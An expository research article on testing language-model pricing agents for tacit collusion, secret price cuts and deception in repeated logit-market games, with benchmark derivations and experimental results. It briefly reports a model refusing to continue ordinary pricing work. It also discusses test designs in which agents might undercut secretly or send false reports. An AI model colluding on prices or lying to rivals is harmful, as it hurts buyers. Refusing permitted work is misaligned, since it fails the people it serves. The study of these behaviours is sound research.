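# Testing language model agents for tacit collusion, defection and deception in repeated pricing games

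## The repeated pricing game and what counts as collusion, defection and deception

A repeated pricing game is a model of a market in which the same few firms set prices repeatedly, each knowing something about what the others did before. In the smallest case, two firms sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to make, and both charge 1.93. Suppose the first firm cuts its price to 1.66. It attracts buyers who would otherwise have gone to its rival or bought nothing, and raises its profit by about 22 per cent. If the second firm keeps charging 1.93, the first firm should have cut sooner, but if the second responds with a low price of its own, the first may end up earning less than if it had never cut.

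Economists care about this situation because it explains how firms can keep prices high without speaking to each other, which competition law has trouble reaching because it mostly targets agreements. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let simple learning algorithms play the game and found that they came to charge well above the competitive level. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4 instead in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, and later studies have run newer models through the same market. Firms have also started to use generative AI for pricing, and Fish and colleagues name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among the adopters.

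In these experiments, a language model agent is a large language model that a program calls once or more per round to choose a price. The model remembers nothing from earlier rounds except what the program supplies, usually a table of past prices, sales and profits and notes the model wrote in earlier rounds. Fish and colleagues' table covers the last 100 rounds. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, gave their pricing agents 30 rounds and a note of at most 60 words. An agent can therefore react to a rival's price cut only while some trace of it remains in the table or the notes. Neither team told its agents how sales depend on prices. The agents see their cost and their results, but only the experimenter knows the benchmark numbers below.

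### The market and its benchmark prices

One market has become the common test bed. Calvano and colleagues chose it because economists had already used it widely in empirical work, Fish and colleagues carried it over to language models, and *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) describes it as the standard benchmark for research on algorithmic collusion. Buyers choose between product 1, product 2 and buying neither. Each of these options has a weight:

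w₁ = exp((a − p₁)/μ)

w₂ = exp((a − p₂)/μ)

w₀ = exp(a₀/μ)

and the share of buyers who pick product 1 is its weight divided by the total:

q₁ = w₁ / (w₁ + w₂ + w₀)

Economists call this logit demand. The two prices are p₁ and p₂, and a is the quality of the products in money terms, set at 2 for both firms. The appeal of buying nothing, a₀, is 0, which makes w₀ equal to 1. The parameter μ measures differentiation, or how much buyers care about anything other than price. At the standard μ of 0.25, a firm that charges 0.25 less than its rival sells about 2.7 times as much. With a much smaller μ, a price gap of a cent or two would send nearly every buyer to the cheaper firm. Each unit costs c = 1 to make, so firm 1 earns (p₁ − c) × q₁ per round.

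Fish and colleagues added two scaling factors that do not change the economics. They multiplied quantities by 100, reasoning that a language model would understand 80.4 units sold better than 0.804. They also multiplied all prices by 1, 3.2 or 10, because a language model's behavior might depend on the currency unit. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) uses the same market, parameter values and factor of 100. Below, both factors are 1.

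The Nash price is the price at which no firm gains by changing its own price alone in a single round. To find it, suppose a firm raises its price by a tiny amount. It earns that amount more on each of the q buyers it keeps. It also loses buyers, q(1 − q)/μ of them per unit of price, and each lost buyer was worth p − c. At the best price the gain and the loss cancel, which gives

(p − c)(1 − q) = μ

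Both firms satisfy this condition at a price of 1.473. Each then serves 47.1 per cent of buyers, and 0.473 × 0.529 is 0.25. Each earns 0.473 × 0.471, or about 0.223. This price is the competitive benchmark. It is well above cost because the products differ, so each firm has some buyers who will pay extra to stay with it.

The monopoly price is the price that a single owner of both firms would choose to maximise their joint profit. This owner loses a sale only when a buyer leaves the market, not when a buyer switches from one product to the other. In the condition above, 1 − q therefore becomes 1 − 2q, the share of people who buy nothing. The solution is a price of 1.925, at which each firm sells to 36.5 per cent of people and 27.0 per cent buy nothing, so 0.925 × 0.270 again comes to 0.25. Each firm earns about 0.337, roughly 50 per cent more than at the Nash price.

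At 1.925, though, neither firm maximises its own profit. If its rival charges that price, a firm earns the most by cutting its own price to 1.662, which gives it 62.2 per cent of buyers and a profit of 0.412.

| Prices | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit | Buyers who buy nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the Nash price, 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 5.7% |
| Both charge the monopoly price, 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.337 | 27.0% |
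| First cuts to 1.662, second stays at 1.925 | 0.412 | 0.201 | 16.1% |

The undercut firm earns less than it would in open competition. The firm that undercuts it earns 0.406 with a 10 per cent cut, to 1.73, so it hardly needs to find the exact best price.

Any price above the Nash price is supracompetitive, whatever its cause. The Nash and monopoly prices both change with the number of firms. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) ran the same market with three firms, where the Nash price falls to 1.37 and the monopoly price rises to 2.00. Firms therefore gain more by all keeping prices high, but a firm that keeps its price high also loses more when the others don't.

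### When a price cut does not pay

Suppose that both firms charge the monopoly price, and each expects the other to respond to any price cut by charging the Nash price forever. A firm earns M = 0.3375 per round when both charge the monopoly price, D = 0.4117 in the round when it cuts its price, and N = 0.2229 per round when both charge the Nash price. It values a unit of profit in the next round at δ units today. The discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for more patient firms.

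A firm that keeps to the high price collects M in every round, a stream worth M/(1 − δ). A firm that cuts collects D once and N ever after, which is worth D + δN/(1 − δ). The cut fails to pay when

M/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δN/(1 − δ)

and some rearranging turns this into

δ ≥ (D − M)/(D − N)

In this market the right-hand side is 0.0742/0.1888, or about 0.39, so the cut is worthwhile only for a firm that values the next period's profit at less than about 39% of the current period's.

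This argument comes from Friedman (1971), *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, restate his result in general form: sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than a Nash equilibrium of the single round. They also point out that Friedman's threat is credible, which is more than he explicitly claimed. Once the punishment starts, each firm is making its best reply to the other, so neither wants to back out. A harsher punishment, with prices below the Nash level, also costs the punisher money, so the punisher must face a penalty for not carrying it out, and whoever would impose that penalty must face one too.

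Deterring a price cut in this market takes far less than permanent reversion. A punishment phase is a run of low-price rounds that follows a suspected or observed defection. Suppose it lasts only one round, after which both firms return to 1.925. The firm that cuts its price gains 0.0742 at once. In the next round it earns N instead of M, a loss of 0.1146, which has a present value of 0.1088 at a discount factor of 0.95. The cut therefore loses the firm 0.035 on balance, about 16 per cent of a round's Nash profit. One round of punishment is enough to deter the cut at any discount factor above 0.65, and two rounds are enough above 0.45.

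With three firms, a single round at the Nash price no longer deters a price cut. The most profitable cut from 2.00 is to about 1.62, which raises the cutter's profit by 0.124, from 0.250 to 0.374. At a discount factor of 0.95, one round of punishment takes back only 0.123, so a second round is needed. Permanent reversion to the Nash price would still deter the cut at any discount factor above 0.49.

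Because these thresholds are low, impatience is unlikely to be the reason if two agents fail to hold a high price in this market. More likely, the agents do not expect their rival to respond to a price cut, or do not respond to one themselves. But the discount factor of a language model is itself a guess. Agents are usually told to maximise long-run profit without being given a discount factor, and Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, say that nobody has a clear picture of how these agents weigh future payoffs. The condition above tells us what a patient, calculating firm would find unprofitable, but it does not predict what GPT-4 will do.

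The threat of punishment fails if the firms know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a price cut in that round, so both firms will make one. They then have nothing to lose by cutting in the round before, and so on back to the start. Lin and colleagues therefore ran 50 rounds without telling the agents how many there would be. Human players still often cooperate in long finite games, and Fudenberg and Maskin show that a small doubt about whether the other player is fully rational can be enough to make that sensible. The theory also allows many equilibria. At a discount factor of 0.95, the threat of reverting to the Nash price can sustain any common price between 1.473 and 1.925, and repeating the Nash price forever is an equilibrium as well. Friedman's argument doesn't determine which of these the firms will reach, so experiments are needed to find out.

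The logit market is one of several test beds, and the incentive to cheat differs between them. In pricing games with identical goods, such as the one in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025), the firm with the lowest price takes the whole market, and firms that tie for it split the payoff. Undercutting by the smallest possible step then nearly doubles a firm's profit, compared with a gain of 22 per cent in the logit market, and reversion to zero profit deters it only if the discount factor is about one half or more. In quantity-setting games, named after Cournot, firms choose how much to produce and the total determines the price, so a firm defects by producing more. Lin and colleagues gave two agents two goods each and measured whether they divided the goods between them, using the concentration of sales and the loss to consumers relative to the Nash outcome. In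 one run with GPT-4.1, each good ended up with a single seller, and consumer surplus was 73 per cent of the benchmark. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its bid, so firms collude by bidding low and defect by bidding higher; Fish and colleagues found results there that resemble those from the pricing game. An advantage of the logit market is that sales respond smoothly to price, so a small cut brings a small gain and the experimenter can grade cuts by size.

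### Collusion, defection, deception

Firms tacitly collude when they keep prices above the Nash price without an agreement, because each expects its rivals to punish a price cut. This punishment, called enforcement, must make the cut unprofitable, and the expectation of it must be the reason prices stay high.

Defection means pricing below the level that the firms have agreed on or settled into, to take a larger share of the market. An agent that tries 1.66 in the third round, before prices have settled, is exploring or simply competing. The word "defection" implies wrongdoing, but defecting from a cartel benefits buyers even though it harms the other cartel member. In the table above, the price cut reduces the proportion of people who go without from 27 per cent to 16. Studies that count defections as failures of cooperation, as they would in a game about sharing a common resource, therefore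 treat an outcome that is good for consumers as a bad one.

A defection is a secret price cut if rivals have to infer it from their own sales or from a noisy market signal, as in Green and Porter's 1984 model. The rules of the market create this secrecy, so the defector does not have to do anything to hide the cut. Deception requires communication, so a concealed defection is a defection accompanied by a message or report meant to make others believe that it did not happen. A firm that cuts its price to 1.66 and says nothing has only defected, but if it also tells its rival that it is holding at 1.93, it has deceived as well.

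Under this definition, many of the best-known experiments cannot produce deception. Fish and colleagues' agents and Tran and Yu's pricing agents can communicate with each other only through their prices. Both sets of agents write notes, but only a later call of the same model reads them, so a false note is a mistake or confusion and misleads no competitor. The definition could be widened to include misleading prices, such as a week at 1.93 to lull the rival before a deep cut. But that would make deception very hard to distinguish from ordinary strategy. With the narrower definition, an experimenter can at least compare a recorded statement with the price the agent actually set.

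The "meant to" in that definition is hard to establish because language models also make false statements by mistake, such as when they misread a table or lose track of which firm they act for. A false message accompanying a price cut is evidence of deception only if the agent could see its true price when it wrote the message. The evidence is stronger if the agent sends false messages only when lying would be profitable.

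### The two indices and what they leave open

To compare runs, researchers put outcomes on a scale between the two benchmarks. The price index is

(average price − Nash price) / (monopoly price − Nash price)

so that it is 0 when the average price is 1.473, 1 when it is 1.925, and 0.5 at about 1.70. The profit index has the same form, with average profit in place of average price and the benchmarks 0.223 and 0.337. Lee and Park, who credit it to Calvano and colleagues, call it a collusiveness score. It turns negative when firms earn less than they would at the Nash price, and 1 is its ceiling.

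The price and profit indices move together when both firms charge the same price between the benchmarks, but they can diverge otherwise. Suppose one firm charges 1.925 and the other undercuts it at 1.662 in every round. The price index is 0.71 and the profit index is 0.73. If both firms instead charge the average of those prices, 1.79, the price index is still 0.71, but the profit index rises to 0.90 because buyers no longer choose a product for its lower price. A price index of 0.71 is therefore consistent both with one firm exploiting the other in every round and with a quiet, even arrangement between them.

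As prices rise above the monopoly level, the price index keeps rising while the profit index falls. In one of Tran and Yu's sessions (a session is one complete run of the game with one set of agents), two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 settled at a price of about 2.56, which is a price index of 2.41. They earned 0.61 times the Nash profit, which is a profit index of about −0.76. The price index alone would suggest a cartel charging more than the monopoly price, while the profit index alone would suggest a price war. Both firms charged so much that most potential buyers bought nothing, and neither index shows why the firms set such high prices.

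How collusive agents appear also depends on which rounds are averaged. Fish and colleagues average prices and profits over the last 50 of 300 rounds, Tran and Yu over the second half of a session, and Lee and Park over all rounds. If a pair of agents starts with high prices and slides towards the Nash price, the same behaviour will look more collusive averaged over all rounds than over the last 50.

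An index measures an outcome, but collusion depends on how rivals would respond to a price change, so a better window or average does not solve the main problem. Two pairs of agents could, for example, post the same prices for different reasons. In the first pair, each agent charges 1.925 whatever its rival does, perhaps because the model defaults to a particular markup. In the second, each agent charges 1.925 as long as its rival does, and drops to 1.473 for a while after a cut. Both pairs earn the same profits in every round and score 1 on both indices. The difference appears if one member of each pair is replaced with an agent that persistently undercuts its rival. Against the first kind of agent, the price-cutter earns 0.412 in every round for as long as it continues. Against the second, it earns less than it would have by keeping its price at 1.925. The records of the original sessions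 cannot be used to tell the pairs apart, because no agent in either pair ever cut its price.

Calvano and colleagues stress this point, writing that for economists collusion "is not simply a synonym of high prices". They give an example from quantity-setting games. Waltman and Kaymak reported in 2008 that learning algorithms restricted output, which raised prices, and called this collusion. But the algorithms restricted output even more when they had no memory of past rounds and gave no weight to future ones. Such algorithms can't punish a rival or be deterred by punishment, so at least in those runs the high prices must have had another cause, most likely that the algorithms failed to learn what was profitable.

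Researchers define collusion differently. Fish and colleagues use a deliberately broad definition from Abada and co-authors, under which algorithmic collusion is any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without a human having designed them to. Lin and colleagues use a third definition, a self-benefiting agreement, tacit or explicit, to divide a market, set prices or limit production. A good argument for the broad definition is that 27 per cent of buyers go without at a price of 1.925, whether or not any firm would punish a price cut. A consumer agency that wanted to measure harm could therefore use the index alone.

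The narrow definition is useful for predicting what will happen next or deciding what to do about it. Tran and Yu argue that an enforced cartel needs a different remedy than prices that stay high because the agents misread their market. Calvano and colleagues add that firms would soon abandon algorithms that grossly fail to optimise, so high prices without enforcement would be temporary. I find the second argument weaker than the first.

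Two agents that each hold their price at 1.925, whatever the other does, earn about 51 per cent more than the Nash profit, and an owner who sees those figures has little reason to replace the software. The high price lasts until a competitor starts cutting its price and finds that the others don't respond.

In this market, a firm that considers only the current round lowers its price when its rival does, so a price cut made in response to another does not by itself show punishment. Such a firm's best reply to a price of 1.925 is 1.662, and its best reply to 1.662 is about 1.555. Tran and Yu calculate that, between the Nash and monopoly prices, it lowers its price by 0.36 to 0.44 for each unit its rival cuts. A response counts as enforcement only if it makes the original cut unprofitable, and a firm can respond only if it can detect the cut.

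## Deciding what each firm can see: open prices or secret price cuts

Fish and colleagues show their pricing agents the rival's past prices, as do Tran and Yu, so a rival can see a cut from 1.925 to 1.662 before setting its next price. Open prices are a reasonable model of online retail. Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021) point out in *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* that sellers on Amazon can watch their rivals' prices in real time, whereas firms in electricity and financial markets often can't see what their competitors have just done.

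George Stigler's *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) centres on the harder case, in which firms can cut prices secretly. Cartel members can agree on a list price, but each is tempted to offer a large customer a secret discount. The other members don't see the discount. They notice only that a regular customer has left, or that new customers choose another firm more often than expected, and both can happen without any cheating. How well a cartel holds therefore depends on how quickly and reliably its members can infer cheating from their own sales. Stigler also described the opposite extreme, in which a public authority opens sealed bids and announces who bid what. Nobody can undercut secretly in such tenders, which makes them convenient for cartels.

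A price cut is secret, as in Stigler's problem, only if the rival's price is hidden and something else also moves sales from round to round, so that a drop in sales has more than one possible cause. If demand never changes, a firm that remembers its usual sales can work out that its rival has cut its price. In the logit market, with quantities multiplied by 100, a firm that charges 1.925 sells 36.5 units when its rival charges the same price and 21.7 when the rival cuts to 1.662.

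### The trigger price

Edward Green and Robert Porter turned this into a repeated game in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). Their firms set quantities, and a random shock to demand also moves the market price. Each firm sees the market price and its own output, but not what the others produced. When the price is low, a firm can't tell whether a rival overproduced or demand was weak.

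The firms start by restricting output and continue as long as the price stays above a trigger level they all know. Once the price falls below the trigger, every firm switches to the ordinary competitive output for a fixed number of rounds, regardless of the price during those rounds. They then return to the restricted output, and the trigger applies again. Because they all see the same price, they start and end the punishment phase together without communicating.

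A high trigger price catches more cheating, but it also lets weak demand set off more price wars. A long war deters cheating more but wastes more profit each time. Wars do have to end, because under Friedman's threat of permanent reversion, the first bad demand shock would leave the firms competing forever.

Jean Tirole's textbook *The Theory of Industrial Organization* (1988) has a simplified version with only a few lines of algebra. Two firms sell identical goods, so the cheaper one gets every buyer. In each round, demand vanishes with probability α. A firm with no sales cannot tell whether demand vanished or its rival undercut it. Both firms charge the monopoly price until one of them sells nothing, then price at cost for T rounds, then return to the monopoly price. A firm that undercuts knows that its rival sold nothing, so here too both firms know when a price war begins.

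Let m be one firm's profit in a normal round at the monopoly price, H the value to a firm of being at the start of a high-price round, and W its value at the start of a war. Then

H = (1 − α)(m + δH) + αδW

W = δ^T × H

A firm that shaves its price slightly takes the whole market and earns 2m instead of m, but a war follows for certain. If demand happens to vanish, the cut makes no difference, because the firm sells nothing and the war comes anyway. Cheating therefore fails to pay when the extra m is no larger than what the war costs:

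δ(H − W) ≥ m

Solving the first two equations for H and substituting gives

2(1 − α)δ + (2α − 1)δ^(T+1) ≥ 1

With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, a one-round price war makes the left-hand side 0.972, which is too small to deter cheating, since a firm that cheats gains m at once and loses only 0.74m later. With two rounds, the left-hand side is 1.037 and the later loss rises to 1.31m, so cheating no longer pays. The shortest sufficient war is therefore T = 2. Demand vanishes on average once in ten high-price rounds, and two rounds of war follow, so the firms spend two rounds in every twelve, or a sixth of the time, in price wars even though neither ever cheats.

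They would not want the wars to be any longer. H is 7.7m with two-round wars and 4.7m with permanent reversion, compared with 9m if each firm could see the other's price and no innocent wars occurred. As the noise grows, the arrangement becomes expensive and then impossible:

| Probability that demand vanishes | Shortest sufficient war, at δ = 0.9 | Share of rounds spent in price wars |
|---|---|---|
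| 0.05 | 2 rounds | 9% |
| 0.1 | 2 rounds | 17% |
| 0.2 | 2 rounds | 29% |
| 0.3 | 4 rounds | 55% |
| 0.4 | 8 rounds | 76% |
| above 0.44 | none is long enough | – |

Each firm in this equilibrium can work out that cheating is unprofitable, so when it sells nothing, it can conclude that demand vanished and nobody cheated. Yet it must still fight the price war, because if firms forgave bad luck, cheating could pass for bad luck and would become profitable again. This rule is hard to follow for an agent that reasons in words about what probably happened. If a language model sensibly decides after a bad round that demand was weak and keeps its price high, it removes the only thing that deterred its rival from cheating.

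### What a price war proves

In a session of 300 rounds with α = 0.1 and two-round wars, about 25 price wars would break out even though no firm cheated. A researcher who took these wars as signs of defection would misread all of them. The price index would average about 0.83, so a score well below 1 can come from a cartel that is working as designed.

The absence of a price war is no better as evidence, because a firm can cheat without starting one. In the market that Calzolari and colleagues use, the price equals a demand level, either 290 or 310 with equal probability, minus the two firms' total output. Production costs nothing. When each firm produces the cartel output of 75, the price is 160 if demand is high and 140 if it is low. If one firm instead produces 95 when demand is high, its profit rises by about 11 per cent and the price falls to 140, the same as when demand is low and nobody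 cheats. With a trigger price below 140, this cheating goes unpunished. With a trigger above 140, it starts a price war, but so does low demand, which occurs in half of all rounds. If the firm produces 95 when demand is low, the price falls to 120, and its rival can tell that low demand alone isn't the cause.

The experimenter has to log every firm's true price or output in every round, along with the demand shock and what each agent saw. The experimenter can then sort price wars by whether they followed a cut, a bad shock or neither, and identify cuts that went unanswered. Without the log, an agent that never cheats but reacts to noise looks much like one that cheats and gets punished.

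### Learning algorithms that see only the market price

A follow-up to the 2020 pricing study tested whether the same kind of learning algorithm could collude in this market. The method, Q-learning, keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from each action in each situation, and corrects one entry after every round. The algorithm picks actions at random at first, then increasingly picks the one with the highest estimate. In the follow-up, the situation was just the last market price. Each algorithm chose among 15 outputs between 70 and 105, and at roughly a third of the 37 possible prices it could not be sure how much its rival had produced.

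Calzolari and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions of each setting and compared four:

| Profit index after learning | Fixed demand | Random demand |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm sees both past outputs | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Each firm sees only the past price | 0.90 | 0.76 |

Random demand lowers profits by about 0.04 when firms can see each other's outputs and by 0.13 when they see only the price. The researchers attribute the difference, about 0.09, to imperfect monitoring. Comparing the cell with visible outputs and fixed demand directly to the cell with neither shows a drop of 0.08, but that comparison changes both conditions at once. Surprisingly, when demand was fixed, the algorithms did better seeing only the price (0.90), even though price and output then carry much the same information. The researchers suggest that a smaller table gets more practice per entry, or that simpler strategies are easier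 to coordinate. An experimenter who deletes the rival's price from a language model's prompt should expect a similar complication, since the prompt also becomes shorter and simpler. A control session with the price hidden and demand fixed would measure that effect separately.

With one round of memory, an algorithm cannot follow Green and Porter's rule, because it cannot count how long a price war has lasted. The low price that started the war would recur during it and keep it going. The algorithms avoided this problem by varying how hard they punished. After a low price they raised output, but by little enough that the next price was somewhat higher, so the next response was milder. The punishment faded over several rounds and the market returned to its collusive level. When the researchers forced one algorithm to overproduce, the other responded more harshly if demand was low, when it could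 not mistake the extra output for a bad shock. The algorithms also fought price wars after bad shocks when neither had cheated, as the theory requires.

This smooth response is an average over 1,000 sessions and may describe few actual pairs, because strategies varied considerably with each pair's random exploration. Much of what an algorithm had learned applied only to its old partner. When the researchers matched trained algorithms with new partners, the profit index fell from 0.75 to about 0.40 and took a few thousand rounds to climb back above 0.60.

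More noise weakened collusion further. With five demand levels between 250 and 350, the index was 0.72 when firms saw only the price and 0.84 when they saw outputs, and the estimated effect of imperfect monitoring was about 0.17. At fairly high prices the algorithms now barely reacted to a change, so small deviations went unpunished. Adding firms had a modest effect. With the original noise, the index was 0.73 for three firms and 0.67 for four. These figures suggest that hiding rivals' prices would not be enough to stop algorithmic collusion.

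It is unclear how far these results carry over to language models. The algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, while a language model session lasts a few hundred at most. A language model would have to start with some idea of how to respond to an ambiguous signal, or form one quickly.

### Language models told to punish what they cannot see

The closest test with language models is a trading game by Tran and Yu, in which two traders privately learn an asset's value each round and place orders for it. Other traders add random orders, and a market maker sets the price from the total. Heavy orders move the price against the two traders, so both earn more if both hold back, and a trader defects by ordering more. Tran and Yu measure how heavily each trader orders by intensity, the size of an order per unit of the asset's value, which is 0.71 for each trader in the Nash equilibrium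 and 0.53 in a cartel.

To check that they could detect punishment, the researchers told some traders to punish. Two copies of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, were told that they had agreed on an order intensity of 0.35 and should order at 1.0 after a breach. In one version, each trader saw the other's orders. In another, each saw only the total order flow and was told to punish when last round's total exceeded the agreed amount by more than 1.0, one standard deviation of the random orders. The researchers then made a copy of the market, forced one trader in it to order more for a round, and compared the other trader's orders with its orders in the original market. The section on forced price cuts explains this method in full.

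When orders were visible, the other trader raised its intensity by 0.34 ± 0.16. When only the total was visible, the response was 0.06 ± 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the deviation was profitable. The traders' combined intensity was 0.97, compared with the agreed 0.70. They punished a lot, but mostly in response to noise, and Tran and Yu classify the result as false alarms.

Simple arithmetic suggests that the rule was more at fault than the model. If both traders comply, the random orders alone exceed the threshold in about 16 per cent of rounds in which the asset has a positive or negative value. Once both punish, their own heavy orders raise the chance of another alarm in such a round to about 61 per cent. If rounds with a value of zero never raise an alarm, traders who followed the rule exactly would spend about a fifth of all rounds punishing each other, with a combined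 intensity of about 0.96, which is almost exactly what the researchers measured.

Even a trader who followed the rule perfectly would miss most real deviations. The most profitable deviation from the agreed order raises the chance of an alarm from 16 per cent to about 41 per cent when the asset's value is far from zero, and to about 25 per cent when it is closer. Unlike this rule, Green and Porter's model has firms ignore the signal during a price war and return to high prices after a fixed number of periods, which avoids the runaway alarms.

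The failure of this control makes the results harder to interpret for traders who were not instructed to punish. When these traders saw only total order flow, Tran and Yu found significant responses about as often as chance would produce them. But the typical test could detect only responses of about 0.05 or more, roughly the size that instructed traders showed, so a null result is weak evidence about whether a trader would punish. The tests with visible orders are more informative. The typical one could detect a response of 0.06, well below the 0.34 that instructed traders showed, and none of the 24 tests found significant punishment.

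Q-learning did not reproduce its success in this market either. At the standard level of noise, Tran and Yu's Q-learning traders held back but did not respond when one of them deviated. With a tenth of the noise they did respond, but too weakly to make the deviation unprofitable. Whether learning algorithms can enforce a cartel through a noisy signal therefore depends on the market and the amount of noise.

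### Noisy demand with open prices

Fish and colleagues also ran their pricing game with random demand, though this only resembles a test of secret price cuts. In each round they drew a₀, the appeal of buying nothing, from −0.05, 0 and 0.05 with equal probability. They added a sentence to the instructions warning that market conditions constantly change and that the same price might earn different profits on different days. They ran 21 sessions of 300 rounds with GPT-4 for each of two versions of the instructions. Prices and profits stayed above the Nash level under both versions, much as they had with fixed demand.

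The table of past prices still included the competitor's, however, so an agent could see directly whether its rival had cut its price and did not need to infer this from its own sales. These runs show that GPT-4 agents keep prices high when their profits fluctuate, but not what happens when a firm can hide a cut. Rivals' moves were also visible in the same researchers' auction experiment, where a losing bidder saw the winning bid and a winning bidder saw how much it would have needed to bid to win.

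Hiding the competitor's column would not have changed much, because the shocks are so small. When both firms charge 1.925, the shocks move each firm's sales between 34.4 and 38.4 units. If one firm cuts its price to 1.662, the other's sales fall to between 21.0 and 22.4 units, far below that range. In a round when demand is strong, a firm could cut its price to as low as about 1.86 and still leave the other's sales within the normal range. That would raise its profit by about 8 per cent, so the noise could hide some cheating, but not the most profitable cut.

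Neither Fish and colleagues nor Tran and Yu hide rivals' prices from language models in a pricing game. Their experiments therefore don't show whether the models can keep prices high when they have to infer that a rival has cut its price, or whether they would undercut rivals in secret.

### Setting up a test with hidden prices

To answer these questions in the logit market, an experimenter can remove the competitor's prices from the history and make demand noisier. Suppose a₀ takes one of two values, x or −x, with equal probability. Then x must be about 0.26, five times as large as in Fish and colleagues' runs, for the rival to sell the same amount (24.3 units) in a good round with a cut to 1.662 as in a bad round without a cut. Shocks of this size also change average profits, so the experimenter has to recompute the Nash and monopoly prices before using either index.

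It also matters whether the firms share a signal. If the same shock hits both firms and each sees only its own sales, they can still coordinate, because both sell little after a bad shock and a firm that cut its price knows its rival must have seen low sales. If each firm has its own shocks, it can no longer reliably infer what its rival saw. After a bad round, one firm may start a price war that its rival has no reason to expect, and the rival may mistake the first low price it infers for cheating. Calzolari and colleagues list firm-specific shocks among the factors that could hinder algorithmic collusion and should be studied in future work. Publishing a common figure, such as the average price with some noise added, would restore a shared signal without revealing which firm cut its price.

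If agents do not know that demand fluctuates, they may read every bad round as an attack. But telling them that competitors may be cutting prices in secret suggests the behaviour under study. The prompt can avoid both problems with a neutral sentence, like the one Fish and colleagues added, that mentions fluctuating demand but not secret price cuts.

Finally, the experimenter decides whether the rival ever discovers a secret cut. Even late discovery can deter cutting. Suppose a firm in the logit market secretly undercuts at 1.662 while its rival holds at 1.925, and the rival switches to the Nash price forever once it finds out. At a discount factor of 0.95, the firm is worse off for cutting if the rival finds out after 18 rounds or fewer. Random audits work even better, provided they never accuse an innocent firm. If an audit exposes a cut before the next round, a 3.4 per cent chance of being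 caught is enough to make a single cut unprofitable under the same threat. These figures assume a patient firm that believes the threat.

Delayed disclosure of a price cut is useful only if agents can connect it with the past. In round 50, an agent that sees only the last 30 rounds cannot check a report about round 10 unless the report includes the old prices or the agent kept a note. Until the disclosure, the cutter knows about the cut and its rival does not. If the agents can send messages, the cutter could profit from a false report during that time.

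## Instructing the agents, and how the instructions move prices

The experimenter writes a prompt that gives each agent a goal and the information its firm can see, and small changes in the wording can change prices a lot. Fish and colleagues wrote a template that several later teams copied or trimmed.

### What the agent reads each round

A program builds a new prompt for each agent in every round. The prompt begins with the agent's goal, which is to help a user who sells a product set a suitable price, with the user's long-run profit as the top priority. It then gives the cost of a unit and a price that no customer would exceed, which is $4.51 in an example where a unit costs $1. The researchers included this ceiling, about 2.34 times the monopoly price, to keep the agent from trying absurd prices. It still allows very bad ones, since if both firms charged $3, each would earn about 16 per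 cent of the Nash profit.

The prompt then includes two text files, one for plans and one for insights, which the same model wrote in the previous round. A table of the last 100 rounds follows, with the agent's own prices, sales and profits and the competitor's prices, all rounded to two decimals. The prompt ends with a template where the agent fills in its observations and thoughts, new text for both files, and finally its price as a bare number. The new text overwrites the old, so a note from round 20 stays in the files only if the agent copies it forward each round.

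The agent can see from the table that it has a competitor, but the researchers do not tell it that the competitor is a program, let alone the same model. They also do not tell it how demand works or how many rounds there will be. The prompt contains no mention of retaliation or price wars, and no suggestion that firms might benefit from keeping prices up.

Before having models compete, Fish and colleagues tested whether each of five models could price sensibly as a monopolist, with three runs per model. GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all three runs, while GPT-3.5, Claude Instant, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 Chat 13B never did. Two of the Claude 2.1 runs ended within six rounds because the model refused to continue setting prices. The test matters because a model that can't find a profitable price without a rival may also charge too much with one, and its incompetence would then look like collusion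 in the price index. Tran and Yu ran Qwen3-8B in the duopoly without such a test, and it reached a price index of 3.89 while earning less than the Nash profit.

The notes also help GPT-4 price well. It found the monopoly price in all 12 runs when it kept both files, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers erased both after every round. It still succeeded in all 12 when they erased only the insights, and in 11 when they erased only the plans. These were all monopoly runs, so they show that GPT-4 needed some memory to search for a good price, but they don't test whether it needed memory to keep prices high against a rival.

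### Two endings to the same instruction

Fish and colleagues ran the main experiment in December 2023 and January 2024, using a version of GPT-4 that is now several generations old. They varied only the end of the prompt's opening paragraph. The first ending, P1, encourages the agent to explore many pricing strategies but adds that it "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second, P2, also encourages exploration, including risky or aggressive options, and reminds the agent that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". It also tells the agent to commit to a strategy only when confident that it is the most profitable.

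They ran 21 sessions of 300 rounds with each prompt ending. Under P2, the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.689, a price index of 0.48. Each firm earned 28.6 per round (with quantities multiplied by 100), compared with 22.3 at the Nash price and 33.7 at the monopoly price. Under P1, prices were much higher still (p < 0.00001), in some sessions above the monopoly price, and total profits were close to monopoly profits.

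P2 contains a fact about demand that P1 leaves out, but GPT-4 evidently knew it already. When the researchers asked fresh agents whether pricing below a competitor typically leads to more sales, agents with either ending answered yes in 20 of 20 trials. P2 must therefore have lowered the price by bringing the fact to the agent's attention, or through something else in its wording. The two endings differ in at least three ways: the sentence about undercutting, the encouragement to take risks, and the condition for settling on a strategy. The experiment can't show which of these lowered the price.

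The same researchers' auction experiment tests the effect of a single clause in the instructions. Both versions encourage risky exploration and include the condition for settling, but one adds a reminder that lower bids mean lower payments and the other a reminder that higher bids win more often. In 12 sessions of each version, bidders given the first reminder earned on average 11.5 per cent of the item's value. Those given the second reminder bid almost the full value and earned 0.6 per cent, close to the competitive result of zero. Both reminders are true, and neither mentions the other bidder's strategy.

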